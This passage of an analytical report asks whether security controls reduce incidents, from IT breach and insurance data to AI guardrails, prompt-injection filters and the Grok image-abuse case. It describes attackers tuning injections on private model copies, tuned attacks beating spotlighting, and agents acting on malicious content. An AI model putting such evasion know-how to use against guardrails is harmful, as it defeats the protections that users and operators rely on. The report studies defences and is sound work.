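Here m is the number of organisations in a cluster, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. For clusters of 50 and a ρ of just 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, which raises the 2,300 organisations per group to about 8,000 and the 39,000 to about 135,000.

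If every protected company in the study uses the same filter, data from a thousand customers would show how that filter performed against that year's attacks but provide little evidence about filters in general, because one new bypass could affect them all. Data from fewer companies using a wider range of products would be better evidence about filters in general.

Comparing losses instead of incidents takes even more organisations, because one huge loss can outweigh dozens of small ones. If c is the standard deviation of the loss per incident divided by its mean, and protection changes how often incidents happen but not how large they are, then for rare incidents:

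**organisations needed to compare losses ≈ organisations needed to compare incidents × (1 + c²)**

Suppose the average incident costs $1 million, and c is 3. Under a log-normal distribution, a common model for losses, half of the incidents would cost less than about $316,000. The study would need about 23,500 organisations per group, instead of 2,300, to detect the fall from 2% to 1%. If very large losses are common enough, the standard deviation is not finite and this formula gives no answer.

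Researchers could cap each loss at, say, $5 million, which would make the averages steadier. But the cap would hide any difference in losses above that amount, and avoiding those losses may be the main reason for buying protection.

### Pooling data

When attacks are rare, one remedy is to combine records across firms and years. An insurer or an industry group can collect incidents from thousands of firms, and following 460 firms for five years provides about as many firm-years as following 2,300 for one. Comparing protection across the combined records assumes that the firms count incidents in the same way, that better-protected firms don't face higher or lower risk for other reasons, and that the incident rate stays reasonably constant. For example, if the banks in the pool use filters and the bakeries don't, and banks are attacked more often anyway, an analyst could easily conclude that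 filters cause attacks.

Attackers who adapt can break the assumptions behind a comparison of protected and unprotected firms, even if the firms are similar. Suppose 1,000 firms install protection and 1,000 don't, and each group had 20 incidents a year beforehand. If attackers fail at ten protected firms and then succeed at ten unprotected ones instead, the protected group has 10 incidents the next year and the unprotected group has 30. The protected group has two-thirds fewer incidents than the unprotected group, but the total is still 40. A buyer might still be happy with that result, even though it doesn't help a government that wants to reduce crime.

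Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. A larger pool of firms then contains more victims of the same attack, so each additional firm adds less information than the formula assumes.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than incidents, so a study needs fewer firms to detect a change in them. In one kind of near miss, an attacker tricks an agent into trying to send out a customer list, but a permission check blocks it. If there are 50 near misses for every incident, and 2% of firms have an incident each year, the average firm has one near miss a year. A study would need about 47 firms per group to detect a halving of that rate, assuming the near misses are independent.

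Near misses can stand in for incidents only if the two rise and fall together, but protection can itself change the ratio between them. Suppose a group of firms has 20 incidents and 1,000 near misses, and a new permission check then stops half of the attacks that used to succeed. Those 10 attacks become near misses, so the firms now have 10 incidents and 1,010 near misses. Someone who counted only near misses would conclude that the check had made things slightly worse.

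Counting attempts before the new check acts avoids this confusion, but the count mostly measures how many attacks arrive. It also misses the practice attempts that attackers make elsewhere. Anyone can buy many of the same models and filters, test injections on a private copy, and send only the one that works. If more attackers did this, near misses would fall while incidents rose.

### From a thousand test queries to a million

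A more ambitious remedy is to try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. A query that produces no bad behaviour when run once may still produce it one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The paper estimates it by running the query many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

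The most dangerous queries in a larger set tend to have higher elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these rise in a regular way. If p is the elicitation probability one would expect from the worst of n queries, then for large n:

**−ln(−ln p) ≈ A + B × ln n**

They fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test to find A and B, then extend it to a larger n.

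In an invented example, the most effective of 100 test injections works one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of injections. The most effective injection would then work about one time in 460 among 10,000 injections, one time in 60 among 100,000, and one time in 15 among a million. So even if every injection failed in a test, the results could still indicate that attacks will succeed after release.

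Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all set sizes in their main test of worst queries, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is crude, but it is much more informative than an estimate of zero for an event nobody has seen.

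The method hasn't yet been shown to work for runtime protection. Jones and colleagues tested requests for harmful information and multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, rather than injections into agents. An agent may take dozens of steps before it does harm, which makes very small probabilities expensive to estimate. The deployments in the experiments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but they couldn't afford to check.

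The forecast also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, which their simulated ones didn't. An adaptive attacker tunes its attacks rather than sending a million random variations. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, spotlighting stopped nearly all of the standard attacks but hardly any of the tuned ones. Tuned attacks may be so unlikely in a random sample that a forecast fitted to the standard attacks would predict one only after more queries than anyone will ever send.

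Testers can include tuned attacks in the sample, so that the forecast covers attackers who use the same tuning method. They can also use forecasts to decide where to look. Jones and colleagues tried to predict which of two attack-writing models would find the worse query on a fixed budget, a cheap one or a better, more expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

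They also suggest updating the forecast with live queries after release. This should help when users' habits change gradually, because the sample will include new queries as they arrive. It helps much less against an attacker who develops the attack entirely on a private copy, since the first query the operator sees may be the one that works.

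## Do security measures track fewer breaches in conventional IT?

Companies have run AI agents for only a few years, but they have patched software, filtered email and installed antivirus programs for decades. Breach-notification laws have made many of them disclose their breaches, and insurers have paid enough cyber claims to compare clients who claimed with clients who didn't. So in conventional IT, researchers can check whether organisations that score well on a security measure suffer fewer incidents.

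*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of this kind, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Each study had to cover real systems that faced real attackers, and its outcome had to matter to the organisation as a whole. These criteria excluded tests of whether an antivirus program recognises particular viruses, and would exclude nearly every block rate and attack success rate that AI researchers publish.

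A study they cite of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, shows why they insist on field data. The researchers invented four companies, drew 200 known software flaws at random, and found that 137 of them affected the companies. The controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But the study assumed that the companies installed patches promptly, and it picked flaws at random, whereas real attackers exploit only about 5% of them, presumably the ones that work best.

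### What went with fewer claims

The 18 studies contained 128 variables and used different definitions and statistics, so Woods and Seymour looked mainly at which controls ranked highest within each study. Attack surface, which is everything an outsider could try to attack, came first, followed by speed of patching.

An organisation's attack surface depends partly on its size. In a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, revenue was the best predictor of claims, but few companies would shrink to improve their security. They can instead reduce their attack surface by closing network ports and turning off services they don't need, which is called hardening. When the insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims in 2023, hardening had the largest effect of the eleven controls it tested. The last column of the table below assumes that a ratio of 2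 means half as many claims.

| Control | Marsh's ratio | Implied reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring laptops and servers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 | 31% |

Patching speed ranked second among the predictors in two studies that matched Marsh's claims with outside scans of clients' networks. The insurer Coalition found that clients with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and clients running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

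Hardening and patching require continuing work, and Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. For example, one study of ransomware found no statistical difference in how often victims with and without backups paid the ransom, but 65% of victims who could recover their systems paid, compared with 84% of those who couldn't. Woods and Seymour consider the second result somewhat tautological, but it still suggests that a company should measure whether it can restore its files, not just whether it has copies.

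This ranking has weaknesses. An outside scan can detect open ports and old software but not how well a company monitors its internal network, so researchers have studied the visible controls much more. Many of the sources also sell insurance or security products. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the two best controls are routine maintenance, which IT staff can do by following public guidelines and which is hard to sell.

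The insurer At-Bay reported claim rates of 0.19% for clients using Microsoft's Exchange email server, 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. By the sample-size formula for rare incidents, a study needs about 14,000 clients in each group to reliably detect the gap between 0.19% and 0.07%. Insurers may well have that many, but the industry reports did not consistently give their sample sizes. Clients that choose Google may also be younger or smaller firms that attackers target less.

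### Why a control that stops 99% came last

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Among Marsh's eleven controls, however, it had the weakest effect, equivalent to about 31% fewer claims.

Woods and Seymour suggest that multi-factor login loses some of its benefit when a whole organisation adopts it. An intruder may need only one administrator's account that lacks the second check, and a company with such an account could still truthfully say that it uses multi-factor login.

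Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers. In a study of Google accounts, device-based checks prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. If Marsh works mostly with large companies, it will see more targeted attacks.

The third possible explanation is that clients with multi-factor login differed from the others in ways Marsh didn't allow for, because it tested one control at a time. Multi-factor login could have come last if the firms that adopted it were mostly those that expected to be attacked. The ransomware study suggests a difference in the other direction. In that study, 69% of victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A login check doesn't restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably better run in other ways. That would make multi-factor login look more effective than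 it is, so it can't explain the low ranking.

The two results may be compatible, because a control can only prevent claims that begin with the type of attack it guards against, however well it blocks that attack. Suppose 31% of claims begin with a stolen login, and multi-factor login stops 99% of those. Claims would then fall by about 31%, which gives Marsh's ratio of 1.44 even if every client has set up the control perfectly. The 31% is chosen to match that ratio, and the real share could be quite different.

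### When better-protected firms have more incidents

Comparing protected firms with unprotected ones can make protection look harmful. The usual reason is confounding, in which something else affects both which firms have protection and which have incidents. In this invented example, firms that attract attackers are also more likely to protect themselves.

| | Protected firms | With an incident | Unprotected firms | With an incident |
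|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Unattractive targets | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| **All firms** | **1,000** | **340 (34%)** | **1,000** | **240 (24%)** |

Protection cuts incidents by a third in both kinds of firm, but the bottom row alone makes it look as if protection raises them by more than 40%. Timing can also make protection look harmful, because many firms buy it just after a breach and a survey then records both.

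In their review paper *SoK*, Woods and Böhme (2021) found published studies in which more security spending or more updates went along with more compromises. They propose a causal model in which the threat, the organisation's exposure, and its level of security determine whether attackers get in. In studies that accounted for threat and exposure, security helped explain who was compromised, especially when the study combined several indicators of security.

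Nobody can directly observe the level of security in this model, so researchers estimate it from signs such as open ports or hidden version numbers, according to CyBOK's *Security Economics KG*, a guide to the field. Hiding a server's version number may stop very few attacks by itself, but an administrator who bothers to do it has probably taken other useful precautions that no scan can detect.

The model also has a second stage, from compromise to harm, and a measure associated with fewer compromises can also be associated with more harm from each one. Insurers found fewer claims among clients with cloud email, but IBM found that moving to the cloud was associated with more expensive breaches. CyBOK notes that very few studies measure financial loss, apart from work on stock prices. Even in conventional IT, then, most of the evidence concerns how often attackers get in.

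### What size explains and what security adds

In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) studied 1,259 web hosting companies that keep many customers' websites on shared servers. They scanned 442,684 of the sites for 15 indicators, such as outdated software and insecure cookies, and counted how many of each company's sites appeared on lists of phishing and malware sites in the second half of 2016.

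Hosting companies with more sites on outdated content-management software, such as old versions of WordPress, had more phishing. But once the analysis accounted for the total number of sites using such software, having more outdated sites was associated with less phishing. The main risk seemed to be having the software at all, whatever its version. An analyst who had stopped at the first result would have wrongly credited updates with reducing phishing.

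Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues therefore stopped treating the indicators as causes. They used factor analysis, which groups indicators that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the 15 indicators to four underlying factors. The table shows how much of the variation between hosting companies each model explained.

| | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 71% | 71% |
| Size and the four security factors | 76% | 74% |

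The three-point gain quoted in Woods and Seymour's review is for malware. The largest hosting company had about 3,000 times as many sites as the median one, so almost any factor other than size will explain only a small share of the variation. Among companies of the same size, the model predicts more than four times as much phishing for those at the worst tenth on the web application security factor as for those at the best tenth. That difference is relevant to a manager who can't change the company's size, whereas the three-point gain is of little use to them.

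Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues interpret the difference mainly as evidence for patching. This may give patching too much credit, because their scale scores outdated software 0, patched software 1 and no such software 2. A hosting company whose customers have simple pages with nothing to patch therefore gets the best score. Some of the fourfold difference may come from a smaller attack surface, which would also fit the reversed sign in their first attempt.

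### Reversing the sign in Israel

Few studies in this field try to show that precautions cause a fall in incidents. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a compulsory survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each firm took and whether it had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of the government's 2017 cyber defence guide, 46% of which had handled an attack.

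The team singled out six basic precautions: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. An ordinary regression that controlled for firm size, industry and internet use again gave a seemingly backward result, with firms that had all six about 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident.

To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with its incidents. A lottery that gave some firms free security software would be ideal. The team used firms' answers on whether they had fully implemented the 2017 guide, and 384 said they had. The guide came out well before the incidents in the survey, so these firms had probably taken their precautions before those incidents.

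The published estimates imply that firms that implemented the guide were 15.4 percentage points more likely than similar firms to have all six precautions. They were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the additional precautions account for the whole 5.8 points, then the effect of having all six is:

**5.8 points ÷ 0.154 ≈ 38 points**

This lowers the estimated risk from 80% to 42% for the most exposed firms, which are large, have high revenue, sell online and use cloud services.

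The division multiplies every point of the gap by about 6.5, so the result is very sensitive to other differences between the firms. A firm that follows a 140-page government guide may also have more careful staff or better managers. If those differences accounted for two of the 5.8 points, the estimated effect of the six precautions would fall from 38 points to about 25.

Gandal and colleagues interpret the answer about the guide as a sign of vigilance, and they argue that vigilance affects incidents only through precautions. Even if that's right, it could also work through the 14 other precautions in the survey. Firms with all six of the basic ones had 18 of the 20 on average, while the rest had 13. When the team used the number of precautions instead, going from 13 to 18 lowered the estimated risk for the same kind of firm from 81% to 58%. They derived this 23-point fall from the same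 5.8-point gap. If the other 14 do any good, the 38-point estimate overstates the effect of the basic six.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about five, and the p-value is 0.09. But the result passes the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test, which checks only whether precautions reduce incidents.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported a fall from 69% to 21% for a different set of four precautions and a less exposed type of firm. It also used a statistical model that the later paper describes as inappropriate for a yes-or-no measure of precautions. Both versions found an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

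The team also acknowledges that some firms may have implemented the guide because they had been attacked. This would make the precautions look less useful than they are, so the team considers its estimate conservative. But vigilant firms have other advantages that inflate the apparent benefit, so the estimate may not be conservative overall.

The survey's definition of an incident may matter even more. Firms were supposed to include failed attempts that someone had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm, or roughly 46 of the 993 firms in the sample. A firm with good monitoring notices more attempts, so it may report more incidents while suffering less damage. But if a firm's software blocks attacks automatically, its staff may have nothing to handle and therefore nothing to report. The drop from 80% to 42% could therefore partly reflect less work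 for security teams rather than fewer break-ins, and Gandal and colleagues had too little data on harm to separate the two.

### Antivirus software on fifty laptops

Antivirus software resembles AI runtime protection more closely than passwords or patches do, because it inspects files and behaviour while the computer is in use. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) tested one product, Trend Micro's OfficeScan, in everyday use. The researchers sold 50 volunteers identical laptops with OfficeScan installed and followed them for four months in 2011 and 2012. Each month they checked the laptops with other tools for anything OfficeScan had missed.

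OfficeScan detected 95 of 115 different threats (83%) and missed 20. Two testing laboratories had reported detection rates of 98% and 99% for Trend Micro's antivirus over the same period. At 98%, OfficeScan would have missed only two or three.

Part of the gap depends on what counts as a threat. Twelve of the 20 misses were unwanted programs, such as browser toolbars, that people had unknowingly installed. If only the other eight count as misses, the product caught 92%. But the monthly checks could also have missed some threats, which would make even 83% too high. Trend Micro helped pay for the study, so there is no obvious reason to suspect bias against its product.

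Every laptop had the same protection, but one had 28 detections and 31 laptops had none. People who visited more web pages had more detections, as did people with more computer expertise, although the estimate for expertise is very imprecise. Judging protection by the number of detections would therefore have made the same antivirus software look worse on the experts' laptops.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues call their method a clinical trial, but the study had no comparison group without antivirus software, so it measured a block rate under real conditions and couldn't show how many infections the software prevented.

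### Phishing training with a control group

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, did have a control group. Their trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. Each employee received a fake phishing email every month for eight months. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. The hospital assigned people to the groups at random, so vigilant employees should have been equally common in all of them.

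Phishing training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could report a 94% drop in its click rate even if it had trained nobody.

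A small reduction in clicks on phishing emails may also prevent hardly any breaches. If a criminal emails 1,000 employees and training has lowered the share who click from 10% to 8.3%, the criminal gets 83 clicks instead of 100 but may need only one to break in.

Ho and colleagues also checked a measure that many companies report, the share of staff who are up to date with their annual security course, which averaged 84%. How recently people had taken the course had no significant relationship with whether they clicked. More than half of the visits to the pages that appeared after a click lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

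Among employees assigned interactive training, those who finished a training page had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than the others. But employees chose whether to finish, so this comparison isn't randomized. The team thinks the training itself probably helped, because finishing a non-interactive page had no such benefit. That is some evidence, but people who answer a whole series of questions may differ from people who scroll to the end of a page.

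These results make Marsh's ranking look less reliable. In Marsh's data, security training was associated with about 43% fewer claims, a larger difference than for multi-factor login. In the trial, training lowered the odds of a click by only about 10%. It seems likelier that companies with good training also do many other things well, and that these explain some of the difference in claims, than that Marsh's clients had better training or that training helps in ways unrelated to clicking, though both are possible.

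### What carries over to AI agents

In conventional IT, the best predictors of incidents were how much an attacker could reach and how quickly known weaknesses were fixed. Whether a company owned a security product or had completed a course was much less informative. For an AI agent, the natural counterpart of attack surface is what it can read, change and send, which supporters of containment already want to measure. The hosting study also supports adjusting incident counts for exposure, such as the number of outside documents an agent reads.

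AI runtime protection has a weaker counterpart to patching speed. A patch usually removes a particular flaw, and an outsider can often check the version number to see whether a company has installed it. An update to an injection filter may stop one phrasing of an attack but miss another. A company could still measure the time from the publication of a new attack until its own agents resist that attack and simple variations on it. This seems worth trying, but the claims data on patching don't show that this measure would predict incidents.

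The results for multi-factor login suggest that a high block rate can overstate how many incidents a guardrail prevents. If a guardrail stops 99% of injections but only a fifth of a company's agent incidents start with an injection, it can prevent at most about a fifth of the incidents. The rest might come from wrong answers or from an agent that deletes the wrong files on its own. Buyers should ask what share of past incidents began in a way the guardrail could have stopped.

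Insurers can also learn from old claims in conventional IT, because hardening and patching have been standard advice for decades. Even so, Woods and Seymour discarded studies from before 2017 because the rise of ransomware might have made them obsolete. AI models and the attacks on them change much faster, so a claim from two years ago may involve a model that nobody uses any more.

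## Does AI runtime protection reduce incidents, and what study would show it?

Nobody appears to have published a study that records an AI runtime metric, such as a guardrail's block rate, and checks whether organisations with better scores have fewer incidents. Such evidence is most likely to appear in papers on guardrails that handle live traffic, IBM's yearly study of data breaches, insurers' claims reports from 2025 and 2026, and vendors' surveys. A search of preprints since June 2025 for randomised or before-and-after field studies found papers on deployed guardrails but no incident counts. Companies may have unpublished results of this kind.

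### Guardrails on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's filters for stopping jailbreaks. In December 2025, Anthropic ran them in a shadow deployment, which usually means a system judges real requests without affecting the answers. The filters flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for earlier classifiers. In attack tests, nobody found a single jailbreak method that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

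The first result is the share of traffic blocked and the second comes from an attack test, so neither measures harm. The lower flag rate probably means fewer false alarms, but the rate would also fall if the filter had started to miss attacks.

Google tests its defences against injection in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace products by running simulated attacks with a defence on and then off. Gavish presents the resulting "before and after" figures as measuring "real-world impact", but the tests, though well controlled, can't show what happened to users.

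The security company Sangfor is unusual in starting from real failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes an automated system that retrains Sangfor's guardrail whenever a new kind of threat gets through on customers' live traffic. Between April and June 2026 there were 15 such threats. The system fixed 14 and, after failing twice, handed the other, an attack in a less common language, to human experts. Those experts had previously fixed at most three or four a month. This is good evidence of fast repair, AI protection's closest equivalent to patching speed. But the 15 include only the threats somebody noticed, and fixing them doesn't establish that customers lost less.

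*Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a guardrail in production wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of requests and wrongly allowed fewer than 2%. Whether the second figure is good depends on its denominator. A filter that lets through 2% of attacks is good, but if 2% of all the requests it allows are attacks, the company has a serious problem.

CrowdStrike recommends a measure called "security incidents prevented", based partly on counts of blocked threats. But most blocked threats would never have become incidents. In the LLMail-Inject challenge, only about 1.5% of the attack emails that got past the defence succeeded. If the blocked emails were similar, blocking 1,000 of them prevented about 15 successful attacks.

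### Grok before and after the limits

The closest thing to a public before-and-after study of harm is *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. It covers images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people were using in late December 2025 to undress women in photographs on the social network X. The report found that around half of 20,000 images Grok made on X between December 25 and January 1 showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%.

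This is better evidence than any block rate because outsiders counted real outputs. The cause of the fall is less clear. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that on January 9 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. According to Euronews (2026), X said on January 14 that it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The share had already fallen by then, so the cause could be the paywall, the technical measures if they took effect before they were announced, or public outrage that changed what people asked for.

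AI Forensics' figures are also proportions of images, so if the paywall reduced the total number of images, the number of revealing ones on X fell by a larger percentage than the proportion did. Minimal attire is only a proxy for harm, because it includes pictures that harm nobody.

### IBM's breached companies

IBM's 2026 study asked 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 about both AI breaches and AI controls. AI systems were involved in 21% of the breaches, up from 13% a year earlier, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, while 40% of all organisations surveyed said they used such controls.

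If these percentages refer to the same controls and the same organisations, they imply the following.

| | Breached organisations | With an AI-related breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI access controls | 241 | 10 (4%) |
| No AI access controls | 361 | 116 (32%) |

Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, which can create a difference between those with and without access controls where none exists. The table therefore does not show that access controls prevent almost nine in ten AI breaches. Suppose 1% of companies have an AI breach each year, with or without controls. Suppose also that companies with controls are mostly large, and that 20% of them have an ordinary breach each year, compared with 2% of companies without them. Among breached companies, the share with an AI breach would be 1 in 21 (5%) with controls and 1 in 3 (33%) without. This is almost exactly the pattern in the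 table, even though the controls in this example have no effect.

Selection could produce that result only with a tenfold difference in ordinary breaches, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hindsight may matter more, because a company that has just had an AI breach will tend to decide that its controls were not "proper", even if they were identical to those of a company that had no AI breach and so no reason to doubt them.

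IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that its sample isn't a statistical one, so margins of error don't apply, and that IBM can't tell how far omitted factors might explain the results. The report also excludes very small and very large breaches. The rise from 13% to 21% could also be due to companies using more AI.

IBM's figures offer one value for the average loss, putting the cost of the average 2026 breach that involved prompt injection at $5.89 million. In 2025, 17% of organisations with an AI incident, or about 13, reported prompt injection. If the share was similar in 2026, the $5.89 million average comes from only about 21 organisations. Joos (2026) gives IBM's broader comparison of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI with $4.70 million for the others.

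IBM also reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at companies that used AI and automation extensively in security. That figure is about defenders who use AI, for example to sort alerts, so it doesn't measure the benefit of protecting AI systems.

### What insurers have paid for

The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from the insurer Resilience covers its clients, which are mostly large, with average revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2026, Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents. Phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud made up 85.3% of losses. Some of these frauds used AI, including one in which criminals cloned a chief executive's voice on a call, but guardrails on the victims' own AI systems wouldn't have stopped the frauds.

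The zero is good news, but it isn't evidence that guardrails work, because Resilience doesn't compare clients that have them with clients that don't. Losses of any kind were also rare enough that the zero could be due to chance. Clients made 45.9 claims per 100 policies, and 3.4% of those claims had led to a loss, or about 16 losses per 1,000 policies in six months. If one loss in 20 came from an attack on an AI system, an insurer with 1,000 policies would expect 0.8 such losses and would have a 45% chance of seeing none. Resilience also warns that its 2026 claims will become more expensive as they mature.

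Some AI losses may be recorded as other kinds of insurance claims. Allianz's yearly survey ranks AI second among business risks, yet AI isn't in the top 20 by claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's explanation that many such losses are recorded under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and that most insurers aren't set up to track them. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of cases in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

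Better labels would help only if they separated the losses that runtime protection could prevent from those it couldn't. Allianz's new scheme sorts losses into four types. Direct losses come from an AI system's own mistakes or outputs. AI-related losses include lawsuits over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. AI-accelerated losses come from criminals who use AI, and dependency losses happen when a company that relies on AI can't cope with an outage. A guardrail can help prevent direct losses, but it can do hardly anything about AI washing, such as a misleading statement to investors.

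IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports a 2025 finding by the insurer Coalition that 5% of web privacy claims cited chatbots. The same caution applies to this figure. Those claims alleged that the chatbot's provider had intercepted customers' conversations. A guardrail wouldn't prevent such a claim, and one that sends each message to another company for checking could even lead to one.

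### What security leaders report

Teleport (2026), which sells access-control software, reports the largest published difference in incident rates between companies with and without a control. It commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Of the organisations whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what each task required.

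Overall, 59% had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related incident. If the two groups cover everyone, about 146 organisations had over-privileged AI and 59 didn't, and about 10 of those 59 organisations had an incident. A gap that large isn't due to chance. But companies that use AI for more things will tend to give it more access and also have more incidents, and someone whose AI has just caused an incident is more likely to describe it as over-privileged.

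Teleport later states the result as cause and effect, claiming that least-privileged access "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". Another result from the same survey shows why that inference is risky. The organisations most confident about their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones. Confidence might make people careless, as Teleport suggests, but confident companies probably also give AI more work to do. Still, the result for privileges agrees with the evidence on attack surface in conventional IT, so it deserves a better test.

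Another vendor's survey seems to contradict the insurers. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 501 US leaders for IRONSCALES, which sells email security. In it, 77% said an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case. By contrast, Resilience had no losses from such attacks in six months. Both can be right because the survey's definition is broad. An agent that repeats a wrong figure from a misleading web page could count, and most cases may have cost nothing or less than the deductible.

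The table puts the evidence that comes closest to comparing real outcomes first.

| Source | Outcome counted | Comparison group | Exposure (counted per) | Who counted | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | Grok on X two weeks earlier | Image sampled | Outside non-profit | Paywall and outrage changed who used Grok and how |
| Teleport | Known and suspected AI incidents | Companies whose AI had more access | Company | Security leaders, for a vendor | Wider use of AI |
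| IBM | Breaches of AI systems | Other breached companies | Breached company | Interviewees, for a vendor | Selection and hindsight |
| Resilience | Insured losses | None | Policy | Insurer | Few attacks |
| Allianz | Confirmed AI losses | None | Not adjusted | Insurer | Losses filed elsewhere |
| Hinton, on IRONSCALES | Agents that acted on bad content | None | Company | Security leaders, for a vendor | Broad definition |
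| Gavish | Simulated attacks that succeeded | Same system, defence off | Simulated attack | Developer | Real attackers use other methods |
| *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* | Threats missed, then fixed | Manual repair | Three-month period | Developer | Other threats went unnoticed |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Flagged requests | Earlier classifiers | Request | Developer | Different traffic, or missed attacks |
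| *Persona Guardrail* | Wrong blocks and wrong allows | None | Request or attack | Developer | Errors that reviewers missed |
| CrowdStrike | Blocked threats | None | Not adjusted | The company using the tool | Most would have failed anyway |

The first three rows are weak evidence that restrictions are associated with less harm, and two of those concern access rather than filters. The other rows are not evidence of whether runtime protection reduces incidents.

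### When attackers move elsewhere

A control can stop every attack of one kind without reducing total harm by the same amount, because attackers may switch to another target or method (displacement).

After the January 9 limit on X, people could still make images without a subscription in the standalone Grok app, Bloomberg reported. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app would produce much more explicit images than X, including full nudity. When it examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19, most of the content was nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records that Reuters could still obtain such images after the restrictions.

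None of this proves that people moved from X to the app, since they may have been using both all along. To find out, someone would have to count the images made on X, on Grok's website and app, and with rival image generators, before and after the change. They would have to count images rather than shares.

In conventional IT, criminals may have changed how they extort companies in response to better backups. Among Resilience's clients, the share that said they had backups an intruder can't alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year. During 2025, the share of extortion claims in which criminals stole data without encrypting anything rose from 49% in the first half to 65% in the second. Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen files. In 2026 the share fell to 46.4%, but only because more criminals both stole and encrypted data, and just 7.1% relied on encryption alone. The criminals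 could also have had other reasons for the change.

A simple formula shows how much displacement matters:

**harm avoided = A × (L − m × s × L′)**

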